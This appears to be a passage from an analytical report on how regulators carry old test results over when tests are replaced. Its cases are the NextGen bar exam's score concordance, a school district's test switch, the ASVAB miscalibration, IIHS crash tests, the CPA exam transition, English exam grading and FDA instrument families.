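But the October 2024 prototype had no consequences for the people who took it either. NCBE accepts that low motivation is a limitation of both studies, and notes that the prototype group's pass rates were generally lower than those in live exams. If a difference in effort between two groups of volunteers can shift the link by 3 or 4 points, the difference in effort between volunteers and candidates seeking a licence might shift it further.

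NCBE argues that the range was never based on the concordance alone. This is true, but much of the other evidence comes from the same October scores, which were used to set the scale and in the pass-rate model. The Hofstee method also needs actual scores. The Angoff estimates are the best protection against the problem, because the panellists were judging the questions and not how hard the volunteers had tried.

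Two law-review articles made the criticism before the first live exam. Foster and Gutowski (2026), in *Breaking the Cycle*, note that NCBE paid prototype takers $1,500, that many graduates would be exhausted in October after months of preparation, and that most would have stopped studying. They warn that "artificially deflated scores" would become the baseline for the new pass marks. London, Gutowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Keystone State Should Forge a New Path to Lawyer Licensure*, make a similar criticism of the earlier pilot tests, where people were paid to attend and had little reason to do well. They also complain that NCBE had not made clear how it would calibrate the new scores against the old.

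The two articles aren't independent, because Foster and Gutowski helped write both. Their authors favour replacing or reforming the exam. NCBE has an interest too, because it sells the exam.

Foster and Gutowski argue, more fundamentally, that if NextGen tests different skills, scores on the old exam should be irrelevant to it, and aligning the two will just reproduce the old results under a different number. This is only half right, because linking the pass marks tends to keep the share of people who pass near its old level but doesn't determine who they are. Graduates who memorise badly but draft well could fail the old exam and pass NextGen, while graduates with the opposite strengths could do the reverse, leaving the pass rate unchanged. How often this happens depends on the missing correlation between scores on the two exams.

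They also doubt that the old scores were a sound anchor, because graders ranked each essay against others from the same state. They think a candidate might have scored differently in Texas than in New Mexico, which has far fewer candidates and only one law school. If they are right, some of that inconsistency carries over into the concordance.

### The first live results

The first real sitting took place in July 2026. NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) reports that 2,640 people finished. In Washington State, 647 people could not take the exam because the venue's infrastructure failed. Some sites in Maryland and Missouri had network trouble on the first day, but candidates there could still finish. *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund* (Hill, 2026) reports that NCBE later contributed to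 a fund for the Washington candidates.

Three states, Connecticut, Maryland and Missouri, set their pass marks on the new exam at exactly the scores that NCBE's table matches to their old pass marks. NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026) lists results for both years, so these three can be compared with states that kept the old exam. The comparison below is simple arithmetic on that list, not an NCBE finding.

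| State | Exam in July 2026 | Pass mark, 2025 and 2026 | Passed in 2025 | Passed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | NextGen | 266, 616 | 58% | 63% |
| Maryland | NextGen | 266, 616 | 63% | 69% |
| Missouri | NextGen | 260, 610 | 79% | 77% |
| New York | old | 266, 266 | 70% | 67% |
| Texas | old | 270, 270 | 75% | 70% |
| Illinois | old | 266, 266 | 74% | 71% |
| Pennsylvania | old | 270, 270 | 77% | 73% |

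The four states that kept the old exam are typical. NCBE lists results for 32 jurisdictions that used the old uniform exam with the same pass mark in both years. Pass rates fell in 28 of them, and the combined rate dropped from about 73% to 69%. Rates rose only in Utah, Vermont and Wyoming, which each had fewer than 320 candidates.

NCBE (2026) reports that the national mean on the old exam's multiple-choice part fell from 142.4 in July 2025 to 140.7 in July 2026. That part is equated from year to year, so harder questions do not explain the fall. The departure of ten jurisdictions for NextGen does not explain it either, because over the years the mean has been nearly the same with or without them. The 2026 candidates seem to have been slightly weaker than those of 2025.

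The combined pass rate in Connecticut, Maryland and Missouri rose from 67% to 70%. It should have fallen to about 63% if candidates there had slipped as much as those elsewhere and the mapping had preserved the old standard exactly. Each point of pass mark changes the pass rate by 1.3 percentage points, so the 7-point difference is what one would expect if the new pass marks were 5 or 6 points too low. Tired volunteers in October 2024 would have produced a difference in the same direction.

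This is suggestive but far from proof. It rests on three states with about 1,900 candidates in total, and Missouri's pass rate fell, though by only 2 points. Pass rates also vary considerably from year to year. Among the 32 jurisdictions that kept the old exam, the changes ranged from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 3. Still, pass rates rose in both Connecticut and Maryland, while none of the jurisdictions that kept the old exam and had more than 400 candidates improved.

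The candidates may also have differed. According to UConn Today's *UConn Law Graduates Tackle New Bar Exam*, Connecticut graduates could still take the old exam in another state and transfer the score home. If the weaker ones did so, the pass rate in Connecticut would rise even with a perfect mapping. The number of people taking the exam there hardly changed, from 448 to 436, but the mix of candidates could still have changed. Candidates may also have prepared harder for a new exam. The network trouble in Maryland and Missouri is unlikely to explain a rise, since it would be more likely to lower scores.

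Other NextGen states provide weaker evidence. Washington lost most of its candidates. Oregon and Idaho both had a pass mark of 270 in July 2025, which maps to 620, but they chose 615 and 616. Going by the prototype results, the lower marks alone would raise their pass rates by 4 or 5 percentage points. Oregon's pass rate rose from 75% to 80% and Idaho's fell from 81% to 80%, so these results don't clearly support either side.

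Among people who had taken a bar exam before, the pass rate rose from 27% to 38% in Connecticut and from 26% to 40% in Maryland, stayed at 34% in Missouri, and fell by between 7 and 15 points in New York, Texas, Illinois and Pennsylvania. This pattern could arise if scores on the old and new exams are imperfectly correlated. Most repeat takers failed the old exam, some of them because of a weakness that matters less on the new one.

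However, NCBE warns that states define first-time and repeat takers differently. Maryland's figures imply that first-time takers fell from about 74% of its candidates in 2025 to 64% in 2026, a drop large enough to suggest that the state changed how it counts them.

Repeat takers could still provide a better paired study than either of NCBE's. People who failed the old exam in February 2026 and sat NextGen in July took both with a licence at stake, so low effort is much less of a worry. NCBE could match their two scores. The sample would include only people who had failed and then had extra months to study, but the comparison would show whether the link near the pass mark was off by several points.

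### Moving a score between states

An error of a few points matters most when a state accepts both exams at once. NCBE lets each state decide whether to accept scores from elsewhere, and in January 2026 Foster and Gutowski complained that graduates could not tell how states still using the old exam would treat NextGen scores. The Illinois Supreme Court has since decided that Illinois will accept NextGen scores earned elsewhere, although the state will not give the exam itself until February 2028.

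If Illinois follows NCBE's mapping, its pass mark of 266 becomes 616 for these applicants, so a graduate who passed in Missouri with 612 would not qualify. If the new marks are 5 or 6 points too low, a graduate who qualifies with 616 has done about as well as someone who scored 260 or 261 on the old exam, which is below Illinois's pass mark.

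## What happened to pass rates after tests were replaced

The NextGen results cover a single sitting so far. Three older test replacements have much longer records: a school district's switch to a new achievement test, a new version of the US military's entrance test, and a series of tougher crash tests for cars.

### A school district that changed its test

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991), Koretz, Linn and two colleagues studied a large, poor urban school district that used commercial multiple-choice tests and published each school's median score. The district's third-graders took one test, which the researchers call Test C, until the spring of 1986, and another, Test B, from 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools, which by then had been preparing pupils for Test B for four years.

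Scores are in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is the national median for the spring of third grade, and each 0.1 stands for about a month of schooling. The figures are for the median school.

| | Test C, 1986 | Test B, 1987 | Test B, 1990 | Test C, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.83 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the test changed and had fully recovered by 1990. Results in England fell and recovered in a similar way after exam reforms.

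The fall in 1987 does not prove that the old scores were inflated. Test B's norms (the national results that define an average score) were seven years newer than Test C's, and harder. When the researchers converted the 1990 Test C scores to newer norms, the mathematics medians dropped by a month or two, so the norms may explain about that much of the fall. Pupils and teachers were also less familiar with the new test.

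Giving Test C again in 1990 removed both complications, because the questions and norms were the same as in 1986. If pupils had really gained six months in mathematics since 1987, as Test B suggested, their Test C scores should not have fallen below the 1986 level. They were about four months lower. Under the three-part model of a score, the pupils of 1986 had preparation specific to Test C and the pupils of 1990 did not. If the two groups were equally skilled, that preparation had raised the 1986 scores by about four months.

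The groups were made up of different children, so they might not have been equally skilled. Some schools' intake had changed a lot, and schools where minority enrolment had grown tended to lose more on Test C (the correlation was about −0.3 in mathematics). But average minority enrolment had hardly changed, so changes in intake cannot explain the overall fall.

Low effort is another possible explanation, because the researchers' tests had no consequences. To check, the researchers gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of Test B a few weeks after the real one. The medians were within one month of each other, which is some evidence against low effort, though recent practice could have hidden a small drop. The result also suggests that teachers had not simply drilled the exact questions on Test B, since pupils did about as well on different questions of the same kind.

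About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990, which allows a comparison of the same children's scores. In mathematics, the median pupil was at the 67th national percentile on Test B and the 51st on Test C, with the norms matched to within a year. In vocabulary, the median percentiles were 48 and 35. In reading, they were 42 and 38, a much smaller gap, perhaps because reading scores on Test B had barely risen since 1987.

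The researchers also built a test that covered the same content as Test B but used other question types, such as open-ended questions. These types are harder for everybody, so the researchers first equated the new test to Test B in two other districts. After this adjustment, pupils still scored seven months lower in mathematics than on Test B, and three months lower in reading. Much of what they had learned apparently depended on the form of the question.

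The gaps also varied between schools. One school's mathematics median was three years and three months lower on Test C than on Test B, and five of the 36 schools were at least a year lower. Test B's grade-equivalent scale stretches high scores, which exaggerates the largest gaps, but a parent comparing these schools would still have been badly misled.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of research on score inflation, objects that Koretz and colleagues conducted their study in an unidentified district with unidentified tests. The complaint is fair, since nobody else can check the results. The researchers had promised the district confidentiality, and another district pulled out weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being recognised. The findings were also preliminary and covered only one grade.

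Comparisons with NAEP provide evidence from outside the anonymous district. Koretz and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Linn, Graue and Sanders that NAEP results did not support the gains states and districts reported in the late 1980s. The National Research Council's later figures from Kentucky and North Carolina are consistent with that finding. However, scores could rise faster on a state's own test than on NAEP without any drilling if students improved most on the topics the state's curriculum emphasises. Giving the retired test again is a better check. Dora's authority could do this cheaply by asking some people who have prepared for the new test to sit the retired one as well.

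### The miscalibrated military entrance test

In January 1976 the US armed forces adopted the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB) as their single test for enlistment and job assignment. To keep the old entry standard, they needed a table that converted the number of right answers on the new versions into percentiles of a reference population. The table was wrong and overstated recruits' scores by 15 to 17 percentile points, according to *Solving a Marine Corps Recruiting Mystery*, a history by CNA, a research organisation that advises the US Navy and Marine Corps.

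A 16-point error changes how the military classifies people. The military calls those between the 10th and 30th percentiles Category IV, the lowest group from which it normally recruits. With this error, someone at the 15th percentile appears to be at the 31st, above Category IV.

The NextGen pass rates may reflect a smaller error in the same direction. A pass mark 5 or 6 points too low is off by about a sixth of a standard deviation, while moving someone from the 15th to the 31st percentile is a shift of about half a standard deviation.

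The faulty table kept pass rates from falling, so they did not reveal the error. Sims, an analyst at CNA, discovered it when he concluded that recruits' real scores were far lower than their official ones. The Office of the Secretary of Defense doubted that the test could be so wrong and ordered follow-up studies from testing companies, which confirmed his result. By then, according to CNA, the four services had taken in about 360,000 people whose scores should have made them ineligible. In 1979, 46% of the Army's recruits were in Category IV, the 10th to 30th percentile. The military corrected the calibration in 1980, and Congress then limited Category IV to 20% of new recruits.

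Sims also found that some recruiters were coaching applicants. This raised scores too, but it is much harder to correct because coaching changed the answers themselves, which no conversion table can undo. Under the faulty table, a recruit's answers were still sound evidence of ability, so anyone with the correct table could work out the real percentile years later. CNA's historical figures show a drop in the share of recruits at or above the 50th percentile after 1976, which CNA attributes mainly to the miscalibration.

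The military's researchers calibrated the next version more carefully. They gave applicants both the new test and an older reference test, in varied order, and removed people with deviant scores, which left 2,375. They repeated the calibration with serving recruits and with high school pupils, which directly tested whether the conversion between the two tests depended on who took them. The three conversions were similar, especially near the pass mark, in the bottom third of the scale, where the services make most of their selection decisions.

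The mistake also gave researchers an unusual chance to study several hundred thousand people who were doing the job despite having missed the intended standard. *Performance of Navy Service Members Erroneously Enlisted* (Boyer, 1981) examined a sample of such men in the Navy. A later Army project used records of more than 150,000 soldiers who had enlisted during the period, including their job-knowledge tests, promotions and early departures. Research generally found that the wrongly admitted recruits did somewhat worse than properly qualified ones, but that many served successfully.

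This is what one would expect from an imperfect predictor. Suppose test scores correlate at 0.4 with performance in service, both measures follow a normal distribution, and 80% of recruits at the 31st percentile perform satisfactorily. About 73% of recruits at the 15th percentile would then perform satisfactorily. A commander with 30 recruits would see about two more failures than usual and could easily attribute them to chance. Among 360,000 people, the same difference would mean about 25,000 more failures. An authority that waits for complaints about job performance may therefore take years to notice that a pass mark is badly wrong.

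### Crash tests that nearly every car had passed

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, rates vehicles as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In its first crash test, the moderate overlap front test of 1995, a car hits a barrier that covers 40% of the car's width. Most vehicles rated poor or marginal at first. By 2012 virtually all rated good, although people were still dying in frontal crashes.

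IIHS therefore added a small overlap test, in which the barrier covers only 25% of the vehicle's width, and kept the older moderate overlap test. It later replaced its side test and then the moderate overlap test. Claims Journal (2012) lists the first small overlap ratings. The ratings from the two replacement tests come from IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* (2021) and *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022).

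| New test | First vehicles tested | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small overlap, 2012 | 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Side, 2021 | 20 small SUVs | 1 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Moderate overlap, 2022 | 15 small SUVs | 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

All the SUVs in the table had rated good on the test that IIHS was replacing. If "good" counts as a pass, only 5 of the 46 first results on the new tests were passes. IIHS later adjusted its criteria for the 2022 test, which lowered one SUV, the Toyota RAV4, from acceptable to marginal.

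IIHS expected low ratings because it was looking for crashes that good cars still handled badly. The pass rate on a replacement test depends on both the test takers and what its designers want to find. The results also show which parts of an old rating carry over to the new test.

The 2022 test repeats the old crash at the same speed and with the same overlap and barrier. The main changes are a second dummy behind the driver and new requirements for protecting it. In all 15 vehicles the occupant compartment again held up well, and the driver dummies showed little risk of injury, apart from a slightly elevated risk to one driver's right foot. The old rating had therefore predicted the driver's result almost perfectly. The vehicles lost their good ratings because of the results for the rear dummy, since the old test did not measure protection in the back seat.

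The 2021 side test hits the vehicle with a 4,200-pound barrier at 37 mph, while the old test used a 3,300-pound barrier at 31 mph. This raises the energy of the crash by 82%. The new barrier also bends around the pillar between the front and rear doors, as the front of a real SUV does, and pushes the doors inwards. All 20 vehicles had a good rating for structure in the old test, but only 8 kept it in the more severe one.

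Ratings on one new test were only weakly related to ratings on the other. The Mazda CX-5, the only vehicle to rate good in the 2021 side test, rated poor in the 2022 front test. The same 15 models appear in both sets of results, though a few are from different model years. With ratings numbered from 1 (poor) to 4 (good), the correlation between the two sets is about 0.2. That figure is very uncertain with 15 vehicles, but it gives no support to the idea that some cars are generally safe and that a car's rating on one test will therefore predict its rating on another.

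#### Protection for the tested side only

Carmakers can also prepare for a test too narrowly. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that had all rated good in the small overlap test, which at the time struck only the driver's side. One SUV performed at the level of a good rating, three at acceptable, two at marginal and one at poor.

The RAV4 was the one that would have rated poor. Its structure intruded up to 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger side than on the driver's side, and the passenger door came open. Two other models looked the same on both sides but still had substantially more intrusion on the passenger side, so IIHS could not rely on inspecting the structure. For comparison, its engineers ran the older moderate overlap test on the passenger side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, and both would have rated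 good. Many models have to pass that test in countries where people drive on the left, which gives makers a reason to protect both sides.

This resembles what happened in the school district, where mathematics scores rose much more on the test that counted than on a similar one. One-sided strengthening doesn't explain every lower rating, though. IIHS thought the differences in structural performance in two of the seven vehicles could be normal variation between crashes. A third vehicle's structure performed almost identically on both sides, but it lost its good rating because the dummy's head slid between two airbags. Makers who strengthened one side weren't necessarily acting in bad faith, since IIHS had encouraged them to improve the driver's side first if that let them change more models quickly.

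#### How quickly ratings recovered

When the small overlap test began, about 10% of vehicles rated good and 40% poor. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these rated good after the changes. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that by then virtually every vehicle IIHS tested rated good on both the driver's and the passenger's side. Ratings on the original side test rose similarly, from about 20% of models rated good in 2003 to about 90% by 2012.

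Carmakers are now catching up on the newer tests. To earn a 2026 IIHS safety award, a vehicle needs good ratings in the small overlap test and both updated tests. When the awards were announced, 63 vehicles qualified, up from 48 a year earlier, even though the lower award had then required only an acceptable rating in the updated moderate overlap test.

#### Whether the ratings predict deaths

A rising pass rate matters more if the ratings also predict what happens on the road, and the evidence that they do is fairly strong for the original side test. Teoh and Lund found in 2011 that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 70% less likely to die in a side crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. The risk was 64% lower for acceptable vehicles and 49% lower for marginal ones.

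Evidence for the original moderate overlap test is more mixed. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) cites a 2005 study by Farmer of crashes between a good-rated and a poor-rated vehicle of the same type. In head-on crashes, the driver of the good-rated vehicle had 74% lower odds of dying. Across all these crashes, the estimate was 34% lower, but the margin of error included no effect.

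The link between ratings and driver deaths is weaker still for the small overlap test. In *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, Teoh and Monfort (2023) found that the risk of driver death in frontal crashes was 12% lower in good-rated vehicles than in poor-rated ones, and 11% lower in acceptable-rated vehicles. The data could not separate small overlap crashes from other frontal crashes, so the effect in small overlap crashes is probably larger. Even so, a difference of one percentage point is a poor reason to count good as a pass and acceptable as a failure.

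These are observational studies by researchers at the organisation that runs the tests. Some of them adjust for the driver's age and sex and for the vehicle's weight, but people in lower-rated vehicles are also less likely to wear seat belts. Among belted occupants, Schumacher and colleagues estimate that a good side rating cuts the death rate by 47% compared with all lower ratings combined. They had too few years of data to estimate the effect of a good rating on the updated side and moderate overlap tests. Nobody yet knows how much better a good rating on those tests predicts the risk of death than a good rating on the old ones did.

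The old side test may also still distinguish between vehicles, even though many had reached its top rating. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests* examined the measurements behind the ratings. On most of these measurements, at least three-quarters of the vehicles were within the limit for a good rating, yet differences between vehicles were still associated with drivers' risk of death. For instance, the risk was 30% lower when the pillar between the doors intruded 10 cm less.

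### Telling the causes apart

A low pass rate on a new test is not enough for an authority to tell what was wrong with the old results. The authority can learn more by tracking the pass rate for a few years, giving some people the retired test again, and checking the original records.

| What distorted the results | Pass rate after the change | Results if people take the retired test again | Whether the records allow a correction |
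|---|---|---|---|
| Practised content | falls, then recovers as people practise for the new test | lower than before the change | rarely, because practice changed the answers |
| A link that is too lenient | holds up or rises | some who passed the new test fail | yes, if the raw scores survive |
| A ceiling | falls, then recovers as people improve | nearly everyone still does well | partly, if detailed measurements survive |

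Practised content and a ceiling can produce the same fall and recovery in pass rates, so a recovery doesn't show whether ability has improved. Checking that requires a measure nobody was preparing for. In the school district, most of the recovery in mathematics did not carry over to Test C, another test of the same subject. For the original side crash test, data on road deaths suggest that much of the improvement was real.

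The causes can also occur together, as they had in the small overlap test by 2016. Many vehicles were rated good, and some of them protected only the side that IIHS tested. IIHS introduced a passenger-side test in 2017 and now combines the two sides into a single rating.

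## How regulators justify carrying old results over

IIHS can publish a new crash rating next to an old one and let car buyers decide how much weight to give each. A licensing board has to accept or reject an old result, and it usually decides in advance with a general rule. The four rules below come from accountancy, school exams, medical testing and car emissions. Each rests on a different reason, and the evidence offered for them is very uneven.

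### Overlapping content: the US accountancy exam

To become a certified public accountant (CPA) in the United States, a candidate must pass an exam in four sections. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the exam. State boards, which work together through the National Association of State Boards of Accountancy (NASBA), issue the licences. Until December 2023 the sections were auditing (AUD), financial accounting (FAR), taxation and regulation (REG), and Business Environment and Concepts (BEC).

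In January 2024 BEC disappeared. Candidates now take new versions of the other three sections, plus one specialist section of their choice:

- BAR: business analysis and reporting
- ISC: information systems and controls
- TCP: tax compliance and planning

CPA candidates can pass the exam's sections one at a time, so many were partway through when it changed. Under NASBA's *Transition Policy Announced for the 2024 CPA Exam* (2022), a pass in the old AUD, FAR or REG counts as a pass in the new section of the same name. A pass in BEC exempts the candidate from all three specialist sections.

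NASBA concedes in the announcement that "a perfect transition is not possible" because the two exams differ so much. It adds that the state boards agreed this policy best served candidates, the boards and the public. In its answers to candidates' questions, NASBA says the purpose is to let people continue from where they were instead of starting again.

#### How much the sections overlap

The best support for the rule is a comparison of what the sections cover. AICPA's *Maintaining the Relevance of the Uniform CPA Examination* (2022) reports that substantially all of BEC's content moved to the new AUD, FAR, BAR and ISC, a list that does not include TCP. TCP's new material is personal financial planning and tax planning, and NASBA says it also took over some content from the old REG. ISC has new material too, on topics such as computer infrastructure and data security.

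A BEC pass is therefore reasonable evidence about performance on parts of BAR and ISC and very little evidence about performance on TCP, but the rule treats it as equivalent to a pass on any of the three.

Carrying over the other sections creates a second gap. A candidate who passed the old AUD, FAR and REG in 2023 and then TCP in 2024 has a full set of passes without having taken BEC or any of the sections that now cover its content. A candidate who passed BEC in 2023 and the new FAR in 2024 is not tested on accounting for state and local governments, because that topic moved from FAR to BAR, from which this candidate is exempt. Each exemption looks sensible when one compares an old section with its replacement, and the gaps appear only when one checks what each possible combination of old and new sections covers.

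The second gap is less serious than it sounds, because someone who takes the whole new exam and chooses TCP or ISC also avoids government accounting. The choice of specialist section doesn't restrict what a CPA may do. Someone who passed TCP can sign audit reports, although professional ethics require accountants to accept only work they can do competently. If the boards don't treat a pass in TCP as a qualification in tax, they have less reason to worry that a BEC pass doesn't show skill in tax.

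None of this shows that people who passed BEC would pass a specialist section. That would take a paired study, and neither organisation offered one to support the rule. In *CPA Evolution and the CPA Exam*, AICPA staff members Maslott and Taylor (2025) write that AICPA never intended the sections to have similar pass rates or require similar levels of skill. This makes the exemption hard to defend as a prediction, but regulators can more easily defend it as a decision not to penalise candidates for a change they didn't ask for.

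#### The time limit

A carried-over pass kept its original expiry date. State boards give candidates a limited period, traditionally 18 months, to pass all four sections, and a candidate who runs out of time loses the earliest pass. Someone who lost BEC credit after 2023 had to pass a specialist section instead.

The boards then relaxed this limit. NASBA (2022) recommended that any credit a candidate held on 1 January 2024 should last until 30 June 2025, because there would be fewer chances to take the new exam and scores would arrive late. It wanted all states to adopt the same policy so that candidates would not shift their applications between boards. NASBA (2023) lists goals for the extension that include minimal disruption to candidates, little effect on the supply of new accountants and minimal risk to public protection.

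Each board decided for itself whether to adopt the extension. Many boards also lengthened the normal period to 30 months or more, and some restored credits that had expired during the pandemic. The June 2025 date therefore reflects how long candidates needed to finish and has little to do with how long knowledge of BEC's subjects lasts.

#### The rush to take the old section

Candidates hurried to take BEC once they knew it would be retired. Nationally, they took it 10,826 times in the second quarter of 2023 (NASBA, *Oklahoma 2023 Q-2 CPA Exam Performance Summary*, 2023) and 37,726 times in the fourth quarter, when it made up just over half of all sections taken (NASBA, *Oklahoma 2023 Q-4 CPA Exam Performance Summary*, 2024).

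The table compares pass rates for BEC and the three new specialist sections. The 2022 figure comes from Accounting Today's *Passing or failing?* The figures for the new specialist sections come from AICPA's *24Q1 CPA Exam Pass Rates* (2024) and *Learn more about CPA Exam scoring and pass rates* (2025), and from a later AICPA summary.

| Section | 2022 | April–June 2023 | October–December 2023 | January–March 2024 | All of 2024 | All of 2025 |
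|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEC (retired) | 60% | 59% | 38% | – | – | – |
| BAR | – | – | – | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| ISC | – | – | – | 51% | 58% | 68% |
| TCP | – | – | – | 82% | 74% | 78% |

North Carolina's accountancy board suggests in its *NC CPA Exam Candidate Bulletin* (2024) that many people took BEC before they were ready. The figures fit this explanation, since BEC's pass rate fell by 21 percentage points between the two quarters of 2023, while rates in the other three sections fell by only 2 to 5 points.

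Even so, the rush produced far more passes, with about 14,400 in the last quarter compared with about 6,400 in the second. All of these people reached the same pass mark, but a pass from the last quarter is probably weaker evidence of ability. When a group is less well prepared, a larger share of those who pass do so narrowly and with the help of luck.

The bivariate normal model used earlier for passing a second test shows roughly how large this effect could be. Suppose BEC and an equally demanding successor correlated at 0.8 within each group, an invented figure because no one has published the real one. In a group where 59% pass each test, about 83% of those who passed the first would pass the second. In a group where 38% pass each, about 74% would, even though the tests and pass mark are the same.

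Dora's authority could expect a similar rush if it announced in autumn that it would accept old-test certificates earned before January. It could avoid some of the rush by accepting only certificates earned before the announcement, though people already studying for the old test would object.

#### What the later pass rates can show

Pass rates on the new sections don't show whether the exemption was justified, because exempt candidates didn't take those sections. Maslott and Taylor estimate that about 47,000 candidates were exempt through BEC credit. In all of 2024, candidates took fewer than 20,000 specialist sections, compared with about 128,000 core ones.

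The three sections also attract different people. AICPA found that TCP candidates were better prepared for their section than BAR and ISC candidates were for theirs. Many TCP candidates had done well in REG, and some may have worked in tax as interns. The table's pass rates of 78% for TCP and 42% for BAR therefore can't be taken as a typical BEC holder's chances of passing. The rates also count each sitting separately, so someone who fails BAR once and then passes adds one failure and one pass.

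NYSSCPA, the New York state society of CPAs, reports in *Why CPA Disciplines Should Not Be Chosen Based on Pass Rates* that Maslott expected TCP's pass rate to decline gradually after its first quarter. The rate fell to 72% by the end of 2024 but was back at about 79% in early 2026.

The core sections allow a rougher check. In 2022 the pass rates were 48% in AUD, 44% in FAR and 60% in REG. In 2024 they were 46%, 40% and 63%. The stability is mildly reassuring about the general standard, but AICPA discourages the comparison. Its *Trust in the CPA Exam* (2025) explains that AICPA does not design a new version to have the same pass rate as the old one, and that the people taking the exam in 2024 were an unusual group.

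The boards' records may already contain better evidence. AICPA warned candidates that, subject to state rules, credits still unused after June 2025 would expire and candidates would have to retake those parts of the exam. Results from people who lost BEC credit this way and then took BAR, ISC or TCP could allow the same kind of paired study as those from the bar exam's repeat takers. These people are not typical, since they did not finish in time and some had passed BEC years earlier. But if very few of them passed a specialist section even after several attempts, the exemption would look hard to justify.

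A new test's pass rate can also change quickly. BAR's rose from 34% in the last quarter of 2024 to 47% two quarters later. Maslott and Taylor explain that candidates, teachers and review courses were still adjusting to its more analytical questions. Someone who took BAR in its first year was less likely to pass than an equally able person who waited, and the CPA boards left first-year candidates with that disadvantage.

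### Fairness to a year group: school exams in England

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, took the opposite approach when the government reformed GCSEs, which pupils take at 16, and A levels, which they take at 18. Pupils can't choose which year they sit an exam, and universities and employers compare applicants from different years. Ofqual considered it unfair for a year group to get lower grades just because its teachers had no past papers to work from.

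Ofqual's policy, *comparable outcomes*, assumes that if this year's pupils are about as able as last year's, about the same share should get each grade. The policy carries over the distribution of grades, which is a claim about pass rates and doesn't predict any individual's result.

Exam boards use prior attainment to find out whether two year groups are equally able. For GCSEs, they use the national tests pupils take at the end of primary school, and for A levels, they use GCSE results. For example, a board might divide pupils into three groups by their earlier results and look up how many in each group got a top grade before the reform.

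| Earlier results | Share with a top grade before the reform | Share of pupils before the reform | Share of pupils after the reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Middle | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| Low | 5% | 30% | 20% |

Before the reform, 29.5% of all pupils got a top grade. The new year group has more pupils with high earlier results, so its predicted share is 0.4 × 60 + 0.4 × 25 + 0.2 × 5, or 35%. The board then finds the mark that about 35% of pupils reached on the new paper. If that mark is 58, the new boundary for a top grade is about 58, even if the old paper required 65.

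Examiners also read answers from pupils whose marks are near the proposed boundary, and a board can depart from the prediction if it can justify doing so. A pupil's own earlier results do not affect their grade. Someone from the low group who gets 60 marks gets the same top grade as anyone else with 60.

The argument for the method is strongest in the first year of a new exam, but the method has no set end date, and the exam boards continued to use predictions in later years.

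#### Measuring the dip

Because this method holds the grades steady, a dip in performance after a reform appears only in the marks. If the papers are equally hard each year and the boundary for a top grade rises from 58 to 60, then 62, pupils of the same predicted ability are getting more marks as they and their teachers learn what the exam requires.

Ofqual's researchers have used grade boundaries to look for what they call the *sawtooth effect*, in which performance drops when an exam changes, climbs as the exam becomes familiar, and drops again at the next change. They found that performance rose over the first few years after a reform and then levelled off. Mathematics scores in the American school district that replaced Test C recovered in a similar way.

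Rising boundaries could also mean that later papers were easier. Averaging over many subjects helps rule this out, since papers in most subjects are unlikely to become easier at the same time by accident. But it doesn't help if examiners in all subjects respond to a difficult first year by writing easier questions.

#### Whether the method hides real change

The main objection to comparable outcomes is that it can hide real improvement or decline. Suppose secondary schools teach mathematics much better than before, so that 35% of pupils now reach the standard that used to earn a top grade. If their primary school results resemble those of earlier pupils, the method still predicts that 30% will get one. The exam board then raises the grade boundary until about 30% do, and the improvement does not show in the national results.

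Defenders of the method reply that relying on examiners' judgement was worse, because examiners find it hard to detect small differences in standard between two papers, especially when the papers have different kinds of question. If examiners give pupils the benefit of the doubt each year, grades gradually rise without any gain in ability. Predictions prevent this but still allow results to change when the intake changes.

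This reply is convincing for the first year or two of a new exam, when the effect of unfamiliarity is probably larger than any real change in ability. It weakens over time because small changes in ability accumulate, while the predictions are still based on the assumption that pupils make the same progress as before.

Ofqual accepted that it needed outside evidence. Since 2017 a sample of 16-year-olds has taken the National Reference Test in English and mathematics. The test repeats questions from year to year, and schools do not prepare pupils for it. Repeating the questions is similar to giving Test C again in the American district. Exam boards can consider the results when they set GCSE grade boundaries. However, the test covers only two subjects, and pupils have no personal reason to try hard. Low effort matters less here than it did for the bar exam prototype, as long as each year's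 pupils try about equally hard.

### Shown equivalence: laboratory instruments

A medical laboratory can divide one blood sample into two tubes and run each on a different instrument. An exam board can't do the equivalent with a candidate, who may be tired, remember questions from the first test or try less hard on the second.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on such comparisons in its policy on replacement reagents and instrument families. A laboratory test usually consists of reagents (the chemicals that react with the sample) and an instrument that measures the reaction. Before selling many of these tests, a company must get FDA clearance by showing that its test is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Without the policy, moving a cleared test to a newer instrument could require another application, even if only the size of the sample tray had changed.

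The policy lets the company carry over the clearance if it can complete the following steps:

1. The company checks that the new instrument belongs to the same family as one on which FDA has cleared the test. Members of a family share their general design and capabilities.
2. It works out how the differences between the instruments could affect results. A faster machine might leave traces of one sample in the next, for example.
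3. It writes a test plan and sets the performance criteria before it collects any data.
4. It runs the tests. These may cover how much repeated measurements vary, how small an amount the instrument can detect, and whether both instruments give similar results on the same samples.
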